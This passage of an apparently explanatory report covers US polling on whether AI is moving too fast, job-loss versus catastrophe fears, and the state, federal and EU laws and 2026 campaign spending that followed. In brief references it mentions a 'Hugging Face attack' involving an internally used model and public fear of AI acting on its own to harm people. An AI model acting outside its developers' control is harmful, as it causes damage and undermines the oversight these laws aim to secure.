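| The Economist/YouGov, early May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, late May | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The September figure is the lowest, even though it came after the Hugging Face attack and the executives' warnings. Three pollsters produced these figures using different samples and slightly different questions, so the lower figure isn't good evidence that people became calmer. It does count against the idea that the summer's events created the public's wish for slower AI. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a 2023 poll in which 72% of voters already wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

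That 2023 poll came from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stricter rules for AI, so its sponsorship may have affected the result. But the pollsters in the table, none of which makes AI or campaigns against it, found much the same thing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 pause letter, found in its own survey that nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe.

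The support for slow development looks believable because independent polls found something similar. The support for a pause is harder to interpret, because the words "until safety is proven" give people a reason to agree. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,051 adults in which Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Both results could be right, since a temporary pause isn't the same as stopping for good, but neither is evidence of wide support for the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

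### What people may mean by "too fast"

People who say AI is moving too fast might mean the training of new models, their employer's plans to automate their department, or a chatbot added to their phone without their asking. None of the questions in the table distinguishes between these meanings. A pause in frontier training would please someone who fears superintelligence, but it wouldn't remove chatbots already on people's phones.

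Some people who say AI is moving too fast may mean only that it is moving faster than they expected. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. In other polls, more than 51% say AI is moving too fast, so some of them presumably expected this pace and dislike it anyway.

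Others may mean that AI is moving faster than the law. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Fox News poll in which most voters thought AI was moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly. Someone who thinks this might be content with AI's current pace if Congress regulated it faster.

Polls that make people choose between speed and something else produce much larger majorities for going slow. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, while 23% preferred rapid progress despite the mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 favored rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like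 China. These percentages overstate how many people want a slowdown for its own sake, because few people will say they oppose getting things right, and voters who think companies could be both quick and careful have no suitable answer.

People can also worry about AI without minding its speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story about the September poll, quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque. She thinks people will overuse AI, lose personal connections and become lazy. But she expects any new technology to speed up once it gets going, and AI's speed doesn't bother her.

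### Jobs and human control

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next 10 years, up from 73% a year earlier. Quinnipiac's figure rose faster, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

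These percentages measure how many people expect job losses, but not how large they expect the losses to be. Someone who thinks AI will eliminate 1% of jobs and someone who thinks it will eliminate half both answer "fewer jobs".

People are much less worried about their own work. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 30% of employed people were at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their jobs obsolete, less than half the share who expected fewer jobs overall. In a YouGov poll, 51% were somewhat or very worried about jobs "that you and your family depend upon." So a good deal of the public's fear about jobs is for other people or for the country. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Los Angeles Times quotes, is mainly concerned about job losses, including his own, and imagines driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night.

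Theusch also brought up *The Terminator*, the film in which machines turn on people. In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about 8 in 10 said the same about protecting workers. If 80% gave each answer, at least 60% gave both, so most Americans share both concerns, even if experts and campaigners are divided between them.

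People can want the government to keep AI under control without expecting a catastrophe, because they may think control is very important but also quite easy. But CBS News found in the same month that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, so many of those who want AI kept under control do have this fear.

Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritize human control and the protection of workers, but 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Disagreement over these two priorities probably doesn't explain that 22-point gap.

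Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to compete with other countries, including China, and to grow the economy. Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it, and some Republicans may simply agree with him. The gap between the parties was only 9 points in YouGov's early May poll. It may have widened over the summer, but comparing results from two pollsters is a poor way to measure such a change. If it did widen, party loyalty would be a more likely cause than fear.

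### Does either fear explain the wish to slow AI?

The best evidence would be a published cross-tabulation of the same people's answers about jobs, catastrophe and their preferred pace for AI. The closest polls each lack part of this.

CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), based on a March survey of 2,500 adults, reports that people who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely to want it restricted. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) found that people who thought AI was more likely to cause extinction were also more likely to support a pause. Elsey and Moss work for Rethink Priorities, the think tank that paid for the poll.

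| Poll | Fear it measured | What the fear went with | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, March 2026 | AI will reduce jobs | Wanting AI restricted | Catastrophe, and preferred pace |
| YouGov, May 2026 | AI will replace jobs my family relies on | Pessimism about AI | Catastrophe, and a split by preferred pace |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | AI will cause extinction within 50 years | Support for a pause | Jobs |
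| AP-NORC, September 2026 | None directly, only priorities for government | No published split | A split by preferred pace |

YouGov's results on jobs are the most detailed. Among people who were very worried that AI would replace jobs their families relied on, 74% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, compared with 48% of those who were somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those who weren't worried at all. The relationship is strong, but the very worried were only a quarter of the sample and a little over a third of the pessimists.

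People can also want AI to slow down without being pessimistic. In the same poll, 51% of adults were pessimistic about where AI would end up and 71% thought it was moving too fast, so at least 20% thought so without being pessimistic.

YouGov's totals set a similar limit on how much household job worries can explain. About 49% of adults were only slightly worried, or not worried at all, about the jobs their families relied on, and 29% did not say AI was moving too fast. So at least about 20% of adults had little or no worry about those jobs but still said AI was moving too fast. They may have been thinking of other people's jobs, as a retired couple might worry about their grandchildren's.

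Fear of extinction explains even less of the support for slowing AI. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss surveyed 2,444 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and adjusted the results to match the American population. They estimated that 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. But only 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. So at least 29% of adults, more than half of the pause's supporters, must have had some other reason for supporting it.

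Elsey and Moss also estimated how each attitude was related to support for a pause, holding the others constant. Support was higher among people who expected extinction, worried about AI in daily life, or expected AI to do more harm than good. People who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. Expectations about good and harm were also related to support for having a federal agency regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, but worry and expecting extinction were not reliably related to it.

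So people's hopes may matter as much as their fears, and differences between age groups are consistent with that. In YouGov's poll, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about the jobs they relied on, a larger share than in the population as a whole. Yet they were the age group least likely to say AI was moving too fast (64%, against 79% of people over 65). They were also the most likely to expect economic gains that benefit everyone, with nearly half expecting them, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over.

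The 2023 data on extinction show a similar mismatch. Older people were less likely to think AI would cause extinction, but the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, but they supported a pause more than men did.

These comparisons between groups can mislead about individuals. Within each age group, the people who fear for their jobs may still be the ones who most want AI slowed. The age pattern may not last. According to the Los Angeles Times, people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60 in the September poll. In Pew's series on AI in daily life, the share of adults under 30 who feel more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2026.

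Poll results also differ on whether younger people are more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. CBS News (2026) found in May that they were somewhat less likely than older people to expect this. Quinnipiac found in March that adults born after 1996 were the most likely to expect it, at 81%.

We can't tell from the available data whether fear for jobs or fear of catastrophe is more closely related to wanting a slowdown. Each goes with wanting some kind of restraint, but nobody has compared the strength of the two links. Expecting job losses may not explain much of the disagreement, because 70% to 79% of people expect fewer jobs, so supporters and opponents of a slowdown must mostly share that expectation. The size of the losses people expect might separate the two sides better, but these polls didn't cover it.

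Many people are concerned about control but don't think AI is moving too fast. In AP-NORC's poll, 80% of adults wanted the government to give human control a high priority and 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, so at least 16% held the first view without the second. That is nearly half of the 36% who didn't say "too quickly". They resemble the researchers who see a serious risk but are content with the current pace, though the evidence for the public is weaker because AP-NORC didn't ask how likely people thought a disaster was.

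### Why the ranking of fears depends on the question

In a YouGov poll in the spring of 2023, 44% of Americans said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. Elsey and Moss asked a similar question at about the same time but gave a time limit. Only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Asked to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. 72% said they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives only a little or not at all.

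These figures are compatible, as are AI researchers' answers about extinction. A person might believe AI could wipe out humanity someday, consider nuclear war more likely, and rarely think about either.

Without a prompt, people tend to mention what they can picture, and most can picture a layoff more easily than a loss of control over AI. Elsey and Moss, who hadn't asked about jobs, speculated that people may also dwell more on job loss because they feel they could do something about it.

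Rating scales make fears look more equal than forced choices do. AP-NORC's respondents could call every goal extremely important, and most gave high ratings to goals concerning both workers and human control. A Politico poll, as described by RealClearPolling, instead asked people which problem concerned them most. Higher electricity costs came first with 29%, followed by blackouts with 24% and job loss with 21%. Many Americans already have expensive electricity bills, so this ranking doesn't mean that they mind those bills more than they would mind mass unemployment.

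A poll's list of answers also limits what people can say. Quinnipiac University found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. It offered those opponents three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. People who opposed the data center because they feared superintelligence, or because they thought it would help automate their jobs, could not say so. The result is therefore of little use for judging why people might support Sanders's moratorium.

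Offering a middle option can change how many people say AI is harmful on balance. Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup found that only 39% thought AI did more harm than good, but its respondents could also say that it did equal amounts of both, and 52% did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* notes that in earlier surveys, too, many people said they were equally excited and concerned whenever that was an option.

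Such mixed feelings also appear among people who say they know a great deal about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, half of this group were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything, but 44% were excited, compared with 12%. Regular use doesn't seem to reduce worry much either. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI in August, compared with half of all Americans.

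### Can a message change what people fear?

Unlike polls, which record only which attitudes go together, an experiment can show whether one attitude changes another. In the largest relevant experiment, by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about existential risk didn't make people care less about harms that AI already causes.

Hoes and Gilardi ran the study three times in 2024, with 3,000 people in February, 3,000 in May and 4,800 in June. The headlines came from real news stories, which they had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later rounds, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

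In February, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, the opposite of what distraction would predict. In the June experiment, the rise was smaller and was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses. They had registered 69 in advance across the three experiments, enough that a few would appear to be confirmed by chance alone.

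The only sign of distraction was a 0.42-point drop in May in the rated impact of immediate harms, on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment.

The study has clear limits. Participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, so it can't show the effects of years of coverage. They rated each harm separately, so a person could rate them all highly. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific and balanced the samples by sex and ideology, but these weren't random samples of the public.

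Participants thought existential harms were less likely than immediate ones but rated the impact of the two about equally. Since they scored the possible end of humanity roughly the same as biased decisions and misinformation, the ratings probably reflect how serious a problem sounds rather than how many people it would hurt. The models of Bostrom and Jones need the number of people hurt, which ordinary survey ratings can't supply.

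The study also doesn't show which message would make more people want AI slowed. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they would support a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on ratings of harm. They also didn't test a message about job loss alone. The political scientist Baobao Zhang did so in an older experiment, *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), and found that telling Americans about the threat of automation didn't change the policies they preferred. That was before ChatGPT, when the threat was easier to ignore.

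Comparing differently worded poll questions is a weaker test. In 2023, YouGov described the proposed pause in three ways and found between 58% and 61% support. Elsey and Moss said only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one of YouGov's versions said more than 1,000 had. They also included the view of leaders who disagreed, and found 51% support. The opposing view probably doesn't account for the whole drop, since one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and still got 60%. Moderate changes in wording seem to move support for a pause by up to ten points, enough to reduce a large majority to a narrow one but not to eliminate it.

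### The public, the experts and other countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI and jobs than AI experts are. In April 2025, Pew compared surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts from the second half of 2024. It found that 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. The groups differed even more on AI's overall effect on the country over that period, with 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expecting it to be positive. The public was still pessimistic in February and March, when Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 17% of American citizens expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expected a negative one.

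The experts aren't necessarily right about employment. Pew chose them for their knowledge of AI, not of labor markets, and LeCun's advice to ask economists applies to them too. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed don't clearly agree with the experts. They expected rapid AI progress to shrink the share of adults in the labor force, so an economist who thought rapid progress likely might well answer "fewer jobs" while expecting far less than a collapse. The public and the specialists may disagree less about the direction of change than about how bad it would be, which Pew's question doesn't measure.

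People also differ in what they stand to gain from AI. AI experts are likely to earn more as it spreads, and people who expect to share in the gains seem to feel better about it. In YouGov's poll, 55% of those who thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone were optimistic about its long-term effects, while 69% of those who thought this unlikely were pessimistic.

Americans also seem unusually worried by international standards. Pew asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. Ipsos, a polling company that repeats its AI survey in about 30 countries, found an even wider range in 2024. In China, 83% of respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks,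 compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese respondents are probably richer and more urban than the country as a whole.

These differences make it risky to treat American attitudes to AI as typical of people everywhere, but researchers often have little other evidence. Of the studies of public attitudes that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28% were about the United States, three times as many as for Germany or Britain, and only about a tenth compared several countries. The Pew and Ipsos questions covered AI in daily life and in products, but not whether frontier development should slow down. A South Korean who is excited about AI at work might still want it to.

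## Do the two kinds of risk lead to different regulation?

In September 2026 California governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI bills by state senator Jerry McNerney. The laws impose separate requirements, so a company could break either one while obeying the other. One sets standards for outside auditors who check whether AI companies obey state law, and McNerney justified it by citing the risks of increasingly powerful systems. The other stops employers from letting software alone decide whom to fire.

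About two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but neither law slows it much, and the frontier AI laws that New York and Illinois have adopted don't either.

### Which remedy fits which risk?

The government can help people after they lose their jobs to AI, so it doesn't have to predict which jobs will disappear. But a law meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be in place beforehand, so someone has to recognize the danger before it has hurt anyone.

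| Remedy | Main risk | Frontier development | Deployment and diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance, retraining, other transfers | Economic | No effect | No effect, or faster if workers resist less |
| Tax on automation | Economic | Little effect | Slower |
| Human review of dismissals | Economic | No effect | Slightly slower in personnel departments |
| Limits on data centers | Household costs, sometimes both risks | Slower if widespread | Slower if widespread |
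| Published safety plans, incident reports | Catastrophic | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Audits | Catastrophic | Slower only if failing one has consequences | Slower only if failing one has consequences |
| Testing before release | Catastrophic | No effect if training may continue | Slower by the length of the tests |
| Pause in training | Catastrophic | Slower | No effect on existing products |
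| International agreement | Catastrophic | Slower if it limits training | Depends on the terms |

Some economic remedies depend on AI expanding. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a fund to pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the fund would use revenue linked to the depreciation of data centers, so it would presumably raise more if companies built more data centers.

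Laws meant to prevent catastrophe usually apply only above some threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Regulators can estimate that number before training starts, but a model below the threshold could still be dangerous. A threshold based on capability, such as skill at hacking, relates more directly to the danger, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained.

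The effect on speed depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. Most of the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report incidents and accept audits, which takes staff time but doesn't stop training. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could halt a company completely if the Secretary was willing to use it.

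### State laws on frontier models

California set the pattern in 2025 with SB 53. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the law requires certain developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect employees who warn of serious risks.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act dropped that ban, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as using the same core template. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the act, argued that it mostly held companies to promises they had already made. Although the act addresses catastrophic risk, Leading the Future, a campaign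 fund that Andreessen backs, objected on largely economic grounds, saying Bores's approach would hold back American jobs and innovation.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They will also have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, 2026).

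Governor JB Pritzker said the president and Congress should have passed a similar law, but that many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald. He wanted to stop a few companies from evading accountability and passing the costs to ordinary people. Lawmakers also hoped to create a national standard without Congress. They estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reports. A developer is unlikely to keep different safety procedures for different states.

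SB 315 doesn't let Illinois block the release of a frontier model. BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* describes a report that developers must publish before deploying a new frontier model, but they can release the model the same day they publish it. Fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that needs an annual audit, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. The law's effect will probably depend more on what auditors and employees reveal than on these fines.

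The most useful part of SB 315 may be its requirement that developers' safety plans cover risks from models used internally. This makes the law relevant to incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened before any public release. Newsom overlooked this kind of risk in 2024, when he vetoed a broader frontier AI bill. He objected that the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough attention to whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. That is a good objection to a law about medical errors or unfair hiring, but a weak one when a system could do serious damage from inside the laboratory that built it.

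### California's auditors

McNerney's audit law (SB 813) and a companion bill (AB 1405) regulate auditors more than AI companies. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may check a company's compliance with California's AI laws. They can't review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgment. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the matter being audited at that company in the previous 12 months.

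Neither law requires a company to have an audit. The incentive to have one is legal protection, because a court may consider the audit if someone sues over harm from a model. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that the wording leaves the exact effect unclear.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry shouldn't "grade its own homework". OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it thought a separate California system would conflict with still-developing national and international standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

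METR's work at Anthropic shows why standards for auditors matter. Mother Jones points out that such groups still get access at the companies' discretion, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. California's rules deal with conflicts of interest, but they don't give an auditor the right to enter a company that refuses. Newsom seems to have recognized this gap, because nine days after signing the bills he ordered a study of stronger measures, including inspectors based inside frontier laboratories and a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

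### Fired by AI or replaced by it

SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", takes effect in July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must confirm the decision from the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records, and the employer must tell the worker. The law doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts litigation over its meaning.

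The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. The state chamber of commerce led the opposition, arguing that the bill's definitions were vague and would make it hard for employers to comply, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The opponents had already won some concessions. Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

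SB 947 protects workers from unfair decisions by machines, but not from losing their jobs to machines. If AI eliminated a fifth of office jobs in five years, every layoff could be legal as long as a manager made the decision. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) shows that the committee was concerned about automated scores and recommendations that affect people's lives without proper oversight, and that the bill was never meant to prevent job losses from AI.

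A third law, SB 951, addresses mass job loss more directly. From January 2027, employers who already have to announce a mass layoff must also disclose whether AI or other automation substantially caused it. They must list the jobs and tasks involved, and the state will publish summaries. The disclosures will give California better evidence of how many jobs automation is eliminating, at least where employers admit the cause, but they won't prevent job losses.

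Newsom signed the workplace bills on the same day as a law that makes gene synthesis companies verify their customers and check what genetic material they are sending. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists the gene synthesis law among his AI measures. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of protection against engineered pandemics.

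### Data centers

In November 2026, voters in 43 American cities chose to restrict data centers. Much of the opposition is about electricity bills, water and noise, which are economic or environmental concerns but have little to do with automation. Those voters might welcome the same data centers in another county.

A developer can build elsewhere if only a few cities refuse, but if enough places do, companies have less computing power for training models and serving customers. They can choose which use to cut, so a general shortage might barely affect frontier training while making chatbots slower or more expensive. That would be a poor result for someone who fears superintelligence but wants to keep today's products.

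Congress has mostly tried to reduce the local costs. A bipartisan energy and jobs bill would direct federal regulators to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers, and would change federal permitting. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it. Such a law could weaken opposition to data centers and so help companies build more.

### Europe and the White House

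The European Union (EU) regulates workplace harm and catastrophe under separate rules in one law, the AI Act. The law classes AI used to hire, manage or dismiss workers as "high-risk" and imposes duties such as human oversight. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The model's developer must test it, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, a stronger power than any of the three American states has taken.

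A code of practice from July 2025 explains what these duties mean. Under the code, developers must assess the risks of biological and other weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, but not the risk of unemployment. The Commission presents the rules as a way to make AI trustworthy while giving companies a single European market. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused because it thought the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Airbus, ASML and dozens of other European companies asked for a two-year delay to parts of the Act, arguing that complicated rules would make Europe less competitive.

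The White House accord of September 2026 addresses some of the same issues but is not legally binding. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed that the companies would be responsible for the safety of their own AI. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that the accord was described as "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

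The accord is mainly about safety, not jobs, and it doesn't limit how quickly companies deploy AI. Its supporters can say that it took effect without waiting for Congress and applies to companies that might have fought a law. Newsom cited a lack of federal leadership when he signed his own bills the next day. If a company breaks the accord, the president can criticize it publicly, but no court can fine it. The accord would be more convincing if it specified what a company has to do after a bad audit.

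### Who should write the rules?

The Trump administration's main argument against slowing AI is that China would gain. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of different state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, it had already told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous.

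Colorado's experience suggests that this pressure works even without a court victory. Its 2024 law regulated AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

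The technology industry makes a more detailed economic case. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also has little bearing on laws like SB 315, since a safety audit of a frontier developer shouldn't stop other businesses, such as dental practices, from using chatbots.

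Many supporters of safety rules also want AI to be widely adopted. Public First, a campaign network partly backed by Anthropic, favors stricter regulation, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both Public First and Leading the Future as unabashed promoters of AI. The two groups disagree mainly about how much the government should oversee it.

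Labor groups and populists are more hostile to the companies themselves. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a law that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress creates a safety agency. One of their criteria for superintelligence is the ability to accelerate AI research. If that were enough by itself, METR's findings suggest that some of Anthropic's current models might already qualify, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on how it combines its criteria.

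Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, shares the unions' interest in job losses and the safety groups' interest in dangerous models. He has worked with Democrats on both, but in separate bills. One would make companies report layoffs caused by AI, another would create a federal program to evaluate advanced systems, and a third would let people sue when AI agents hack them.

Conflicts over federal power have brought these critics together. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise draft that combined twice-yearly audits of frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports objections from unions, consumer groups and House Democrats. A safety group complained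 that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, proposes dividing regulation by type of risk. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he says states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders. This makes sense in principle, since Utah can't protect itself from a model that a company trains in Texas. But Congress hasn't passed a law on catastrophic risk, and until it does, Fiefia also wants Utah to require safety plans and incident reports.

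### Campaign money and the November midterms

Public First and Leading the Future together spent at least $117 million on the 2026 elections. Much of Leading the Future's money went through super PACs, campaign funds that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI regulation | Light federal regulation |
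| Prominent backers | Anthropic, Amodei | Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't mean that voters preferred its policies. Its most prominent victory was the defeat of Bores, who lost a Democratic congressional primary in June. OpenAI employees objected to this so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

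The AI funds then mostly avoided close contests. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) connects their change of tactics with a backlash in both parties. One late exception was a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

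White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that AI and cryptocurrency funds had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races that news organizations had called by the morning after the election. The AI networks had spent so little on close general-election races that this tally is probably better evidence about cryptocurrency money than about AI money.

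*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. From January, Democrats can choose committee leaders, summon executives and decide which bills reach a vote. New members include Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, and William Lawrence of Michigan, who campaigned against data centers and has called for a pause in AI development.

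The result has already changed the FRONTIER Act. In November, Trahan proposed that the act override only weaker state laws, so that states could keep stricter ones. She also wants companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. Obernolte hadn't agreed to these changes by the end of the month, so she may lose her main Republican partner.

Democrats still can't pass an AI law by themselves. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding him would take 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 representatives. The incoming majority is also divided. Some of its future committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their authority.

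It is hard to say how much AI contributed to the Democratic victory. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Yet HR NEWS reported days earlier that voters didn't rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. People may overstate AI's importance when asked about it directly, and the exit poll combined AI with data centers. A swing this large would probably have elected many of the same Democrats even if they had never mentioned AI or data centers.

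### What kind of regulation do people want?

An experiment published in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026 tested which AI rules people prefer, which polls about whether AI is moving too fast can't show on their own (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States compared pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random, so they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

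People chose proposals that prioritized safety about 56% of the time and those that prioritized innovation about 44% of the time. This gap of 12 percentage points was roughly four times the gap for either of the other features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small in China to be statistically reliable.

Participants preferred safety by about the same amount for AI at work, in policing and in war. Their views on who should regulate it varied more across the three settings. They wanted governments to regulate AI in policing and war, but for the workplace they had no clear preference between governments and companies. Support for international rules was strongest for war. So people do seem to match regulators to risks to some extent.

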